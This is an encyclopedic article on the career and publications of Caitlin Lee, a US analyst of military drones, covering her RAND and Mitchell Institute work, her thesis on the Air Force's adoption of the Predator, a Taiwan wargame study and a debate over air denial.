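# Caitlin Lee: Career and Publications of a US Analyst of Military Drones

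## Who is Caitlin Lee, and what posts has she held?

Caitlin Lee is an American political scientist who studies how the US Air Force adopts drones and other new technology. She came to the subject as a defense reporter and later wrote her doctoral thesis on the Predator drone. She has since worked at RAND, a nonprofit research institute that works largely for government, and at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, a think tank affiliated with the Air and Space Forces Association. By March 2024 she was directing RAND's Acquisition and Technology Policy Program.

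### Drones, autonomy and the words for them

A drone is an aircraft with no person on board. Specialists often use other names. *The Next Frontier* (2022), a Mitchell Institute paper by Lee and the retired Air Force colonel Mark Gunzinger, uses "uninhabited aerial vehicle", or UAV, which other writers expand as "unmanned aerial vehicle". The Air Force prefers "remotely piloted aircraft", which emphasizes that a crew on the ground still does the flying. The best-known drone is the Predator, which the Air Force adopted in the 1990s and later armed. It fired its first missile at a real target more than two decades ago, in Afghanistan. Lee's Twitter handle, as the Global and National Security Institute lists it, ends in "MQ1", the armed Predator's designation.

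Taking the pilot out of the cockpit does not by itself reduce the number of people needed to operate an aircraft. Lee moderated a panel on this in March 2023, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2023) published the transcript. One speaker, Mike Benitez of Shield AI, which makes software for flying drones, said that today's drones need about four to five times as many people to operate as crewed aircraft do. An air force that wants a thousand new drones cannot staff them that way. The proposed remedy is autonomy, the degree to which a drone can carry out tasks without commands from a human operator. For example, a drone might hold its own course but still wait for a person to pick the target.

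In 2022 the Air Force was using the term "autonomous collaborative platform" (ACP) for its next generation of drones. Lee and Gunzinger define ACPs as drones that fly alongside other combat aircraft in airspace that an enemy defends. Earlier drones, such as those flown over Iraq and Afghanistan, faced little threat of enemy fire. The program to field large numbers of ACPs is called collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). Lee and Gunzinger put loitering munitions, which can wait over an area before they strike, in a separate category. These weapons technically meet the definition of a UAV, but they are designed to be expendable.

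A drone is "attritable" if it is cheap enough that commanders will accept losing it in combat, though for Lee and Gunzinger the commander must also think the operational gain worth the loss. Maj. Gen. R. Scott Jobe, then in charge of plans and requirements at the Air Force's Air Combat Command, told the 2023 panel that seeing CCA as attritable was a common misconception. He said the service meant to reuse the aircraft, and commanders would decide in combat how much risk to take with them. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) apply the word to drones that cost orders of magnitude less than today's purpose-built military systems. The price that "attritable" implies therefore depends on the writer.

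### The dated record

Several institutions have published short biographies of Lee. These share much of their wording, presumably because she supplied it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Only the author's note in *The Next Frontier*, from December 2022, gives years for her earlier jobs.

The later dates come from other sources. The Mitchell Institute (2022) announced her appointment in a press release. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, issued a biography, *Caitlin Lee*, when she testified in March 2024. Her newest post appears in the Global and National Security Institute's *New Class of Non-Resident Senior Fellows* (2024).

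| Date | Post | Source for the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002–2006 | Reporter on homeland security and homeland defense, Congressional Quarterly | Lee and Gunzinger |
| 2006–2014 | Senior aviation reporter, Americas Bureau, Jane's | Lee and Gunzinger |
| 2016–2022 | Political scientist in research leadership posts, RAND | Lee and Gunzinger |
| By May 2022 | Teacher of force planning, Georgetown University | Mitchell Institute |
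| From spring 2022 | Senior fellow and head of the drone center, Mitchell Institute | Mitchell Institute |
| By March 2024 | Director, Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, RAND | USCC |
| From October 2024 | Non-resident senior fellow, University of South Florida | Global and National Security Institute |

### Education and reporting

Lee graduated summa cum laude from Northeastern University with a bachelor's degree in political science. She also has a master's in security studies from Georgetown University and a doctorate in War Studies from King's College London. None of the biographies gives dates for her degrees. The only gap in the table is between 2014 and 2016, and two years is short for a doctorate, so she probably did at least some of her graduate work while holding a job.

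Lee covered homeland security for Congressional Quarterly, a publisher that reports on the US Congress, in the years when Congress was creating a department for it. She then moved to Jane's, a publisher of military news and reference works, where she covered the Air Force's purchases, its operations and the technology it wanted. She reported from the Pentagon and from airbases abroad, including, according to USCC, Kabul, Kandahar and Bagram in Afghanistan. She also covered budgets and acquisition (how the military develops and buys equipment), so her beat overlapped a good deal with the field of the RAND program she later took over.

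The length of her time at Jane's is less certain than the table suggests. Georgetown University's *Caitlin Lee*, an undated faculty profile, says she worked there "for a decade", while the years in *The Next Frontier* add up to eight. Rounding is the obvious explanation, but the profile also gives her six years at RAND, which matches 2016–2022 exactly, and a decade counted from 2006 would end in 2016, when RAND hired her. She may have kept writing for Jane's in some capacity after 2014. The two accounts do not fully reconcile, but the specific years deserve more weight because they come from a paper that lists her as an author.

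### RAND and the Mitchell Institute

RAND does research meant to improve policy decisions. Lee's program is part of its National Security Research Division. According to RAND, the division's recent sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of War (the administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Allied governments and private foundations also pay for some of the work. Many of RAND's clients are the agencies whose decisions it studies, though its publications carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

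During her first period there, from 2016 to 2022, Lee rose into management. She was associate director of the Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, which she would later direct, and acting associate director of the Strategy and Doctrine program in Project AIR FORCE, the part of RAND that works for the US Air Force. Her biographies don't include separate dates for these two posts. Her projects ranged from command and control to the development of officers for joint commands.

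In 2022 she left to run a new center for the study of drones and autonomy at the Mitchell Institute. The foreword to *The Next Frontier* dates the center's founding to March 2022, but the Mitchell Institute wrote in a press release on 9 May that the center "launched today". Most likely the institute set up the center in March and announced it in May. The center is usually called the Center for UAV and Autonomy Studies, but it is named the Center for Unmanned and Autonomous Systems in Lee's author note. Some sources give her title as "senior fellow" and others as "director", but the different names and titles all refer to the same job.

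As of December 2022, Lee was still an adjunct member of RAND's staff, according to the same author note. The end date of 2022 therefore marks only the end of her main employment there, and she kept some connection to RAND until she later returned.

The Mitchell Institute describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and it has a policy against advocating particular companies' products in its research. But its first stated goal is to educate the public about the advantages of aerospace power, and the retired general who headed its parent association in 2022 spoke of a shared mission to advance American air power. Readers of Lee's Mitchell papers should know that the publisher already favored a strong Air Force before she wrote them, though an institute can hold that view and still do careful work.

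### Teaching and a fellowship

Alongside these jobs, Lee teaches part-time at Georgetown as an adjunct assistant professor in the Center for Security Studies. Her course, "The Art and Science of Force Planning", is about deciding what forces a military needs, and how many, to carry out a strategy. Her research also addresses this question, because a drone is only worth buying in quantity if it fills a gap in such a plan.

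On 17 October 2024, the University of South Florida's Global and National Security Institute in Tampa named Lee one of 19 new non-resident senior fellows. The university created the institute to work on issues that involve both technology and policy. Most of the other new fellows came from universities, military colleges and defense companies. Non-resident fellows normally keep their main jobs elsewhere, and the announcement listed Lee as "RAND Program Director".

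### The return to RAND and her present post

Lee returned to RAND between March 2023 and March 2024, but no public announcement gives the exact date. On 8 March 2023, she opened the panel on collaborative combat aircraft by saying that she led the center at the Mitchell Institute, according to the transcript in Air & Space Forces Magazine. By March 2024, USCC was introducing her as director of the RAND program and describing her Mitchell role as a previous one.

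RAND's *Acquisition and Technology Policy Program* describes the purpose of the program she took over as helping US and allied forces get the equipment they need in space, in the air, on land, at sea and in cyberspace. Its researchers study which forces and technologies to invest in, including how to pair autonomous drones with crewed aircraft against enemy air defenses. They have also studied bid protests, in which a company formally challenges the award of a contract, and ways to keep the aircraft, munitions and shipbuilding industries going. They assess new technologies before the military pays for prototypes, and carry out analyses of alternatives, which compare the possible ways of meeting a military need before the government commits to one. Lee shares the program's leadership. In a report for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, the RAND team thanked a leadership group of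 four: Lee, Christopher Mouton, Yun Kang and Aaron Frank.

Lee was certainly the program's director as of 17 October 2024, and probably still was in January 2026. The most recent firmly dated evidence is the Florida announcement of October 2024. An undated biography from the Global and National Security Institute still listed her as director in a copy stored in January 2026, but universities can leave such pages unchanged for years. A copy of Georgetown University's profile of her stored in July 2026 still had her leading the center at the Mitchell Institute, more than two years after the congressional commission had listed her at RAND.

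## What did her research find about the Air Force and the Predator?

Lee was still a reporter at Jane's when she argued for drones that could act more on their own in "Embracing Autonomy", published in the winter 2011 issue of the Air Force's professional journal, the Air and Space Power Journal. The byline is "Caitlin H. Lee", but there is little doubt that this is the same person, since the degrees and reporting jobs in the author note match. The note also lists a second job, as director of academics at the Fairbanks, Alaska, campus of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University.

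### Why drones would need more autonomy

She began with two aircraft lost over Libya that year. In March an F-15E fighter crashed, and the Marine Corps sent six aircraft to rescue its two crew members. In June Muammar Gaddafi's forces shot down a Fire Scout, a remotely piloted Navy helicopter. There was no crew to rescue, and the Navy regretted only the loss of the video feed.

Lee doubted that this advantage would survive a war against a better-armed enemy. The drones of that time had last faced serious air defenses over Kosovo, where the United States and its NATO allies lost at least 15, some to door gunners in helicopters flying alongside. By 2011 China had Russian SA-10 and SA-20 surface-to-air missiles, which reach farther and hit more often than older types, and it had just unveiled a stealth fighter.

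A remotely piloted drone depends on satellite links and GPS signals, which an enemy can disrupt. It also depends on an operator in a ground station, who may react too slowly. Lee gave the example of electronic jamming, in which software on the drone could detect an enemy signal, choose a response and jam the signal before the operator had time to react. In the near term, she thought the software might only identify the signal and leave the response to the operator.

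Her argument depended on this difference of degree. She used a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it tells the human in time to stop the action. At level 10 it decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone. Lee added that, because even a washing machine can work independently of people, a drone's autonomy also depends on how complicated a mission it can handle and how well it copes with changes in weather, terrain and communications.

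On this view, the Pentagon did not have to choose between a crewed aircraft and a fully autonomous one. Mark Gunzinger had written in 2010 that a remotely piloted bomber would be little better than a reusable cruise missile unless it had full autonomy or a human on the ground made all its decisions. Lee replied that a bomber with less than full autonomy might still work in some defended airspace. Eleven years later, they wrote *The Next Frontier* together.

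The Air Force was then planning a long-range bomber that could fly with or without a crew. Lee feared that "optionally manned" would become a political label for an aircraft that nearly always had a pilot in it. She wanted a serious test program for the uncrewed version, though she did not ask for a totally independent bomber. The article is weakest on how near the technology was. Her claim that prototype software could already steer a drone around radars relied on a program manager at Northrop Grumman, which was itself building drones. Lee also reported that General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, thought the technology was not ready, and she cited an Air Force estimate that working out how to check such software might take a decade or more.

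### A thesis about culture

In the same article, Lee wrote that highly autonomous drones might force the Air Force to rethink what it means to be a pilot, or even an officer. Her doctoral thesis, *The Culture of US Air Force Innovation*, later took up that subject through the history of the Predator. She completed the thesis at King's College London in February 2016, and the Journal of Strategic Studies published an article drawn from it online in 2019.

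Lee asked why the Air Force, a service devoted to new technology, adopted the Predator so inconsistently. She concluded that competing cultural norms explain its "uneven and halting approach" to developing and using the drone. Norms here are beliefs that members of a group share about how they should behave.

Judging by the sources she cites, the norm that held the Predator back was the primacy of the pilot in the cockpit. She draws on histories of how fighter pilots replaced bomber pilots at the top of the Air Force, and of how the service resisted the intercontinental ballistic missile, which also has no pilot. Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighter force, resisted drones in Vietnam and then embraced them. Yet the Air Force's use of drones declined around the time Strategic Air Command transferred them to Tactical Air Command. In 1990 the Air Force's *Fighter Weapons Review* ran an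 article called "The Late Great Fighter Pilot".

Faith in technology and reluctance to lose aircrew, by contrast, favored drones. Lee notes that leaders in Tactical Air Command were already highly sensitive to casualties by 1970. This supports her case because it means the norm existed in the service well before the Predator did.

She worked from official command histories, the writings of a former chief of staff, congressional testimony, internal memoranda and the trade press. She also thanked the Air Force's drone pilots for sharing part of their story. Many of the article's notes on the 1990s cite her own thesis, so checking that history requires consulting the thesis for the underlying evidence.

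### How the Air Force took up the Predator

The Predator was close to its first flight in May 1994, and a year later the Pentagon was preparing it for Bosnia. In June 1995 a Serbian missile shot down an F-16 flown by Captain Scott O'Grady. Grissom, Lee and Mueller (2016) write in *Innovation in the United States Air Force* that General Michael Ryan, who commanded NATO's air forces in the region, then used drones in place of crewed aircraft whenever he could. In this case, the wish to protect aircrew clearly favored using the drone.

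Ryan's RAND interviewers also spoke to many of the officers involved in the next step, which came during the 1999 Kosovo war. Predator crews could see Serbian vehicles but had trouble telling strike pilots where to look. Staff at the air operations center in Italy might describe a tank in the woods near a dirt road to an A-10 pilot who could see dozens of woods and dirt roads from 20,000 feet. General John Jumper, who commanded US Air Forces in Europe, wanted to put a laser designator on the drone to mark targets with a beam that bombs could follow.

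Ryan, by then chief of staff, approved the idea about three weeks into the campaign. The Air Force gave the work to Big Safari, an office that modifies aircraft quickly, and by late May three of the modified Predators had reached Bosnia. Air Combat Command, which ran the Predator squadrons, refused them. The local squadron commander declined to fly them without standard technical manuals, and headquarters officials objected that nobody had budgeted for the designator. Big Safari picked its own crews and flew about 12 sorties before the war ended. After the drones returned home, the command removed the designators because of the cost.

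By the spring of 2000 Jumper was running Air Combat Command, and he began a modest effort to arm the Predator, planning to have a combat-ready version by 2004. Meanwhile the CIA wanted unarmed Predators to look for Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Air Combat Command, even under Jumper, and the operations directorate at Air Force headquarters both turned the request down, citing technical risk. Ryan bypassed both and found a colonel, Ed Boyle, who put together a team from across the service.

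That autumn the team flew about 15 missions, with the pilots in Germany and only a small launch crew in Uzbekistan. On 7 September 2000, CIA officials watching the video saw a tall man in white robes, with a security detail, at bin Laden's main compound. The drone was unarmed, and the alternative, a cruise missile, would have taken longer to arrive. The national security adviser wanted some assurance that bin Laden would stay where he was.

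Jumper had sped up his own project that summer. He chose the Hellfire, an Army missile light enough for the Predator, and asked for an operational weapon by April 2001. Air Force lawyers halted the work for ten days while they determined whether Congress had to approve it. An arms-control review stopped it again from October to December because an armed drone might have counted as a cruise missile banned by a 1987 treaty. Big Safari fired the first Hellfire successfully in February 2001. The CIA and the Pentagon then argued over who would pay for the missions and who would authorize a strike. There was still no armed Predator in Afghanistan on 11 September 2001.

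Lee's article cites these same pages of the RAND study for "cultural barriers to weaponisation". They can be read that way, but the recorded objections concern cost, manuals and reliability. A commander who refuses to fly an aircraft without safety manuals may be defending a pilots' culture or just following the rules.

The foreword to Richard Whittle's history of the Predator, which the Mitchell Institute published in 2011, gives a kinder account of the Air Force. It describes a service with many Predator champions and a talent for buying equipment quickly. Its main example is Big Safari. The RAND team also admired Big Safari, but found that its methods were unique in the Defense Department and that more conventional offices resisted its inventions. The two accounts differ largely on how far Big Safari represented the rest of the Air Force.

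### The rival explanations

Before Lee wrote, scholars of military innovation had offered several explanations for why armed forces adopt, delay or reject new ways of fighting. Barry Posen's is civilian intervention, in which political leaders push a reluctant military to change. Some of the Predator's history fits this explanation. Lee notes that Congress routinely paid for more Predators than the Air Force had requested, and Jumper accelerated the armed version just as the White House and the CIA were asking for help. But he had started that work for the service's own reasons. "We were doing this for the Air Force," he told a doctoral researcher. Civilians also caused some of the delay.

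Owen Cote, who studied the Navy's ballistic missiles, emphasized competition between services. He argued that a service innovates when a rival threatens its missions or budget. That might explain why the Air Force would want to own the Predator, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why Air Combat Command turned down the laser-equipped version and then the bin Laden mission.

*Exploring Military UAV Innovation Strategies* summarizes Stephen Rosen's theory that innovation succeeds when senior officers create new promotion paths for younger officers who champion a new way of fighting. Lee notes that until the Air Force began setting up more drone bases in 2016, a drone pilot who hoped to command a wing had only one option, Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Rosen's theory may well explain why progress was slow, but the Air Force did adopt the Predator, even though it offered its crews limited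 career prospects. His theory is also hard to separate from Lee's, since a service run by fighter pilots might neglect drone pilots' careers because of its culture.

### Can culture be a cause?

Lee's other claim is about method. Positivism is roughly the view that social scientists should propose causes and test them against evidence, as natural scientists do. Many scholars of culture think this approach misunderstands norms, which in their view make an organization what it is rather than acting on it from outside, as a budget cut does. To them, asking whether pilot culture caused the Air Force's behavior is a little like asking whether the rules of chess caused a game of chess.

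Lee argues, in contrast to earlier scholarship, that researchers can treat culture as a central force in innovation and still follow positivist principles. She cites the political theorist Alexander Wendt to support the idea that evidence can falsify both kinds of theory. She also observes that Elizabeth Kier, who wrote on culture and military doctrine, criticized causal testing but used it anyway. Lee credits this observation to Stuart Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), a review of the field that she otherwise often disputes.

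Explaining the Air Force's decisions by competing norms risks circular reasoning. If resistance to the Predator is evidence of the pilots' norm, and acceptance is evidence of the norm against losing aircrew, no outcome could count against the theory. Lee's evidence from Vietnam reduces this risk because it establishes the norms before the decisions they are supposed to explain. The theory must also explain why one norm prevailed in Bosnia in 1995 and the other delayed the laser designator four years later.

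Comparing services partly avoids this problem. An essay in War on the Rocks contrasts the Army's Gray Eagle with the Air Force's Predator. The two drones look almost the same to a lay person, but the services use them differently, which the essay attributes partly to culture. Because the drones are so similar, technology can't explain much of the difference, but the services' different jobs could explain some of it.

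Robert Grant's 2020 dissertation, *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, tried to explain which of ten Air Force and Navy drone programs the services adopted. He found that no single cause, including culture, was a convincing explanation on its own. This is a problem for extending Lee's explanation to drones in general, but less of a problem for her account of the Predator, where culture could have mattered a great deal even if it mattered little elsewhere.

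### Six cases of innovation

The RAND study addressed the broader question of when and why the Air Force has innovated. It grew out of talks with an Air Force general in the summer and fall of 2013. Lee's article dates the study to 2014, but she may have been citing a draft, since the team was still interviewing in February 2015 and Grissom and colleagues published the finished work on 13 May 2016.

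The authors counted a change in how forces operate as innovation only if it made those forces significantly more effective. Their summary divides the six cases into seven episodes because the effort against Soviet air defenses first failed and later succeeded.

| Episode | Years | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic reconnaissance | 1946–1972 | Innovation |
| Close air support (attacks that help nearby ground troops) | 1946–1951 | Apparent failure |
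| Protecting nuclear forces from attack | 1950–1960 | Innovation |
| Early efforts against Soviet air defenses | 1960–1970 | Apparent failure |
| Suppression of enemy air defenses | 1975–1985 | Innovation |
| Precision strategic attack | 1990–1999 | Innovation |
| Airborne high-value targeting | 1990–2001 | Apparent failure |

The chapter on high-value targeting, which means hunting particular people, covers the Predator and bin Laden. Grissom and colleagues conclude that Air Force innovation starts with strategy more than with technology. It tends to happen when leaders identify a concrete operational problem and see that the nation needs it solved. In the bin Laden case, the Air Force had the drone and, after Kosovo, the laser designator. Jumper had even identified the operational problem, which was how to hit moving targets. But nobody in the service connected that problem with the White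 House's search for bin Laden.

The authors think that with such a connection the Air Force might have armed the Predator as early as 1998. That seems optimistic, because the treaty question and the quarrel over who could order a killing would still have needed settling, although an earlier start would have left more time for that.

Their general finding also fits some cases better than others. In the chapter on precision attack, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait posed the problem, the Air Force's senior leaders "did not figure conspicuously", and many of the weapons already existed because the service had prepared to fight the Soviet Union. The team chose cases partly because its members already knew them, and it left out classified ones, so the six cases can suggest a pattern but can't establish how common it is.

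In the Army, a new manual or type of unit usually signals innovation. Lee and her co-authors found that a better sign in the Air Force is a new kind of air campaign, regardless of what is in its manuals. They also described "short-cycle innovation", in which operators and developers work on a problem together in repeated peacetime exercises. It falls between technology programs that run for many years and the adjustments that units make from one sortie to the next. They urged the Air Force to protect its capacity for this kind of innovation and to create a formal way of choosing which strategic problems to work on. The service began experimenting with teams of roughly that kind after they had finished writing.

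The strategy finding does not explain why Air Force leaders did not see bin Laden as their problem. Culture, the subject of the thesis Lee was writing in the same years, is a plausible explanation because it shapes which problems an organization notices. But the RAND authors also describe a belief unrelated to crewed flight. Since the Goldwater-Nichols Act reorganized the US military in 1986, more and more Air Force officers had come to think that their service's job was only to supply forces, and that others were responsible for solving the nation's strategic problems.

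## What did she do at the Mitchell Institute?

At the Mitchell Institute, Lee moved from studying how the Air Force had adopted one drone to studying which drones it should buy next. She built up the Center for UAV and Autonomy Studies, co-wrote a study of drones in a possible war over Taiwan, and argued publicly with two analysts who wanted the Air Force to rely less on winning control of the air.

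### The center and its donor

The center was to study the strategy, operations, technology and organization of drones. The institute held an online launch event on 12 May 2022, three days after announcing the center, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Mitchell Institute's New UAV Study Center Looks at Drones* (2022). Lee said that China's missiles and electronic warfare could stop the United States from defending its interests in the region, and that drones might be important in such a fight. David Ochmanek, a RAND analyst, asked the audience to imagine 1,000 drones over Taiwan and the strait, each looking like an F-35 fighter on radar. Chinese missile crews would have to shoot at them, or the drones would find the crews' positions. This idea came up again in Lee's own work.

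In its press release, the Mitchell Institute said "founding support" came from Neal Blue. It did not state the amount or his occupation. According to General Atomics' company biography, *Neal Blue*, he is the company's chairman and chief executive, and the founder and chairman of the affiliate that makes its drones. The company built the Predator and its successor, the Reaper. General Atomics' *Neal and Linden S. Blue Receive Alison Award from AFA* (2023) records that the institute's parent association later gave him an award for industry's contribution to national defense. David Deptula, the dean of the Mitchell Institute, helped present it.

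Blue, the head of a major drone manufacturer, helped to found a center that advises on drones. Lee's main study there followed the institute's policy against promoting particular companies' products. Its drones are invented designs, and it recommends no manufacturer. But the policy doesn't cover whole classes of weapon, and a paper that urges the Air Force to buy more drones helps every company that makes them. There is no public evidence that Blue influenced Lee's conclusions, and some of them, such as her doubts about cost and software, would not help to sell drones.

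### Three missions in a war over Taiwan

*The Next Frontier*, the December 2022 study, came out of a three-day workshop that July. There, more than 40 experts from the Air Force, the Defense Department and industry planned penetrating strikes, which are attacks by aircraft that fly deep into defended enemy airspace. In the scenario, China began an invasion of Taiwan by firing missiles at the island and at US air bases in the western Pacific.

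The experts split into three teams, each with its own mission. Each team first planned its mission with the aircraft the experts expected the Air Force to have in 2030, and these fell short. The team hunting missile launchers wanted 16 stealth bombers to go after more than 60 launchers. As of 2022, the Air Force could have only about 15 bombers of any kind engaging targets in one theater at a time. The airbase team wanted ten B-21 stealth bombers, half of them to deal with air defenses. Its targets were at least 1,500 nautical miles from southern Japan, too far for fighters to escort the bombers.

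Each team then designed three types of autonomous collaborative platform (ACP) to fill the gaps. Six of the nine types were for "counterair" missions, which are missions against enemy aircraft and air defenses. Engineers estimated what the drones would cost, and on the last day the teams had to make them cheaper. The teams rated the risk to their missions before and after adding the drones, as Lee and Gunzinger show in the slides for the study:

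| Mission | Aim | Risk without ACPs | Risk with ACPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ships | Destroy the main warships of a Chinese naval group northeast of the Taiwan Strait | Significant | Moderate |
| Missile launchers | Halve the launch capacity of two garrisons in southeastern China | High | Moderate |
| Airbase | Shut down a bomber base in central China for at least 72 hours | High | Significant |

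"High" is the worst rating here. The two teams whose missions crossed into mainland China thought a commander might not approve the attack without drones.

The drones lowered the risk partly by confusing the defenders. The airbase team gave its drones the same faint radar signature as a B-21, so that Chinese crews could not tell them apart and would fire missiles at the cheaper drones. Ochmanek raised this idea at the launch event, and Lee and Gunzinger quote him on it. The launcher team had each stealth bomber release 24 loitering munitions to search for targets, so the bombers could leave their own radars off, which made them harder to find.

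The airbase mission remained riskier because of the bombers' weapons. Short-range bombs would force the crews to fly close to a heavily defended base, while long-range cruise missiles are so large that a bomber can carry only a few. The team thought a new mid-range weapon would have reduced the risk much further.

The same team gave the study its main example of trading quality for numbers. The team had 16 drones with a radar for tracking mobile missile launchers on the ground. When the organizers imposed a budget, the team took the radar off half of them, which according to the study saved enough to raise the number of drones to 32. The team judged that the risk would remain much lower than without drones.

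The arithmetic is hard to reproduce. At the slides' price of $29 million each, 16 of these drones cost $464 million. If eight kept their radars, the other 24 would have to cost less than $10 million each to fit within the same total, so removing one radar would have to cut a drone's price by two-thirds. The team may have made other savings, or its budget may have been larger. According to the slides, the workshop used cost only to force the teams to make trade-offs, so the example is best read as an illustration of why a commander might prefer many simple drones to fewer, better ones.

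### How much the ratings can show

Each team rated its own designs. The organizers had asked the teams to find gaps in their forces and invent aircraft to fill them, so it is not surprising that the risk went down. The teams also compared a force with the same force plus drones, but did not ask what the money would have achieved if the Air Force had spent it on more bombers or missiles instead. Because the institute promised participants anonymity so that they would speak freely, readers cannot tell how many worked for companies that hoped to sell such drones.

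The more useful results were unfavorable to the drones. Eight engineers estimated prices for the nine types, ranging from $1.7 million for a simple loitering munition to $60.7 million for a large counterair drone. These estimates assumed that ACPs would cost about $1,000 per pound of empty weight, which Lee and Gunzinger call optimistic. The Air Force's existing aircraft for comparable jobs cost $4,000 to $8,000 per pound. The experts were quite willing to lose drones when they imagined themselves as commanders in the first days of a war, but less willing when they thought about paying for replacements.

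Autonomy was a bigger problem. The organizers gave the teams five levels of autonomy to choose from, a simpler scale than the ten-level one in Lee's 2011 article. At level 1, a drone only flags possible targets to a human operator. At level 4, it can continue its mission after losing both GPS and its link to the operator, and at level 5, the operator can deliberately let it carry out a task on its own. The teams chose level 4 or 5 for all nine types. For six of the types, the teams wanted groups of drones that would coordinate with one another without an operator.

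The lower risk ratings depended on this software, but the scientists and engineers at the workshop were not confident it would be ready soon, and nobody knew what it would cost. Air Force experts told the institute afterwards that the first ACPs would have more modest abilities, such as taking off and landing by themselves.

### The recommendations and the missing sequel

Lee and Gunzinger wanted the Air Force to start anyway, and they made eight recommendations. Their central advice was to buy large numbers of modest drones, including some for counterair missions from the beginning, and to get them into combat units quickly. The airframes should be modular, so that the Air Force could install better software as it became available. Special experimental units would try out the drones, change them and pass what they learned to ordinary squadrons. This resembles the "short-cycle innovation"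 that Lee and her RAND colleagues had urged the service in 2016 to protect.

They also called for a published plan, further unclassified wargames, better cost data and new mid-range munitions. Their last recommendation was to raise the Air Force's budget by 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation for a decade or more. This recommendation has the least to do with the workshop, since the figure comes from an earlier Mitchell Institute paper and the three teams' work could not have tested it.

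According to the foreword, Lee and Gunzinger would publish a second paper in 2023, on counterair missions and air superiority (enough control of the air to operate there without prohibitive interference from the enemy). They don't seem to have published it. In February 2024 the institute published a study of the same subject, *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare*, by Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman (2024). It was based on a July 2023 wargame that used drone designs from an earlier Mitchell workshop, so it was probably the planned sequel with a different team. By March 2024 Lee was back at RAND.

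The new study partly revised the old one. In the 2023 game, teams could choose drones that cost over $40 million and nearly matched a modern fighter. The teams hardly used these drones in the first days because they did not want to lose them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*. They sent cheap, expendable drones first and moderately priced ones later. This time the institute identified some of the players, including an executive at General Atomics.

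The institute continued this work after Lee left. By March 2025 it had held a third exercise on these drones, which it described in *Logistics While Under Attack Key to a CCA Force Design* (2025).

### The argument over air denial

Maximilian Bremer, then an Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco, of the Stimson Center think tank, had meanwhile drawn a different lesson from the war in Ukraine. In *Air denial* (2022), they wrote that perhaps the biggest surprise of the invasion was that Ukraine had kept a larger and more advanced air force from controlling its skies. Air denial means contesting airspace so that the enemy cannot control it, without trying to control it oneself. They wanted the US Air Force to make this one of its core missions. Their shorter article, *US Air Force needs to embrace air denial as a core mission* (2022), called for a shift from penetrating strikes by crewed aircraft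 toward swarms of thousands of small, cheap drones.

Lee replied on 28 February 2023 in *Winning the Air Battle for Taiwan*, an article for War on the Rocks. Much of her case was about distance. Ukraine fights at close quarters on its own land, whereas US forces would have to cross an ocean. The Taiwan Strait is about 100 miles wide, and Chinese missiles would push drone bases back to Japanese islands or perhaps the Philippines, so Lee thought drones might need a range of at least 1,000 nautical miles. The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that Ukraine flies, has a range of about 100 by her figures, and a commercial quadcopter can fly for 46 minutes.

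She also wanted drones that could survive by being stealthy or too numerous to shoot down. They would need enough autonomy to cope with jamming, and sensors and weapons that could find and hit an invasion force. She agreed that air denial might suit Taiwan itself, as the weaker side.

Lee's second argument was that air denial doesn't deter, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, occupied part of it and kept bombing the rest. This is weaker than her point about range. If Ukraine's air defense was as surprising as Bremer and Grieco say, Russia didn't know about it when it decided to invade, so it couldn't have deterred the invasion. The war is better evidence for her narrower claim that air denial does not protect a country's cities and power stations once the fighting has begun.

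Bremer and Grieco replied in *In Defense of Denial* (2023) that Lee had misdescribed their strategy, which they said was based on mobile ground-based air defenses, with cheap drones as an addition. Their complaint is only partly fair. Lee's remark that "quadcopter dogfights" would not decide America's next war doesn't describe their proposal, but she did list its missiles and guns, and their own earlier article had emphasized the drones.

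They mainly argued that China has the harder task because it needs control of the air to cross the water safely, while the United States only has to deny it that control. They cited a finding that modern amphibious operations without air superiority have succeeded just 14 percent of the time. Their model was the Battle of Britain in 1940, when the Royal Air Force only had to survive until autumn, not destroy the German air force. It survived, so Hitler postponed the invasion.

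They also warned that strikes on mainland China could lead to nuclear war, because China may keep its nuclear and conventional command networks together. Lee's article had not addressed this point, which applies directly to her workshop, where two of the three missions were attacks on the mainland. *The Next Frontier* lists nuclear escalation in an endnote among the political risks that the workshop did not specifically address.

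Both sides wanted to convince China that an invasion would fail, but they disagreed about what that would take. Lee preferred a strategy that Ochmanek calls "blunt and hold", in which US forces sink the invasion fleet before it can secure a foothold on Taiwan. Under that strategy, some aircraft have to get close to the fleet, and short-range drones are of little use. Bremer and Grieco thought it would be enough to make Chinese leaders doubt they could control the air above their own ships. That would be cheaper and less provocative, but its success depends on how much risk those leaders are willing to take, and nobody outside Beijing knows that.

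The two positions have since moved closer. In *The Future of Airpower Is Denial* (2025), Grieco and Bremer proposed a campaign that starts with air denial and shifts to air superiority once the enemy has worn itself down, an idea they had sketched at the end of their 2023 reply. They also quoted Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, telling Congress that he would aim for "windows of air superiority". Lee had written in 2023 that US forces needed at least small windows of air control. The two sides now disagree mostly about whether to fight for those windows at the start of a war or later.

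### Taking the human out of the loop

Lee was most direct about autonomy in a late 2022 interview with the trade publication Breaking Defense, *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key*. She called a drone's life in Ukraine "nasty, brutish, and short" and mentioned estimates as low as nine days. As in 2011, she worried about jamming. She said the military can keep strengthening a drone's satellite link or let the drone make some decisions itself. Even then, drones that work together need to communicate with one another, and people still need to find out what happened.

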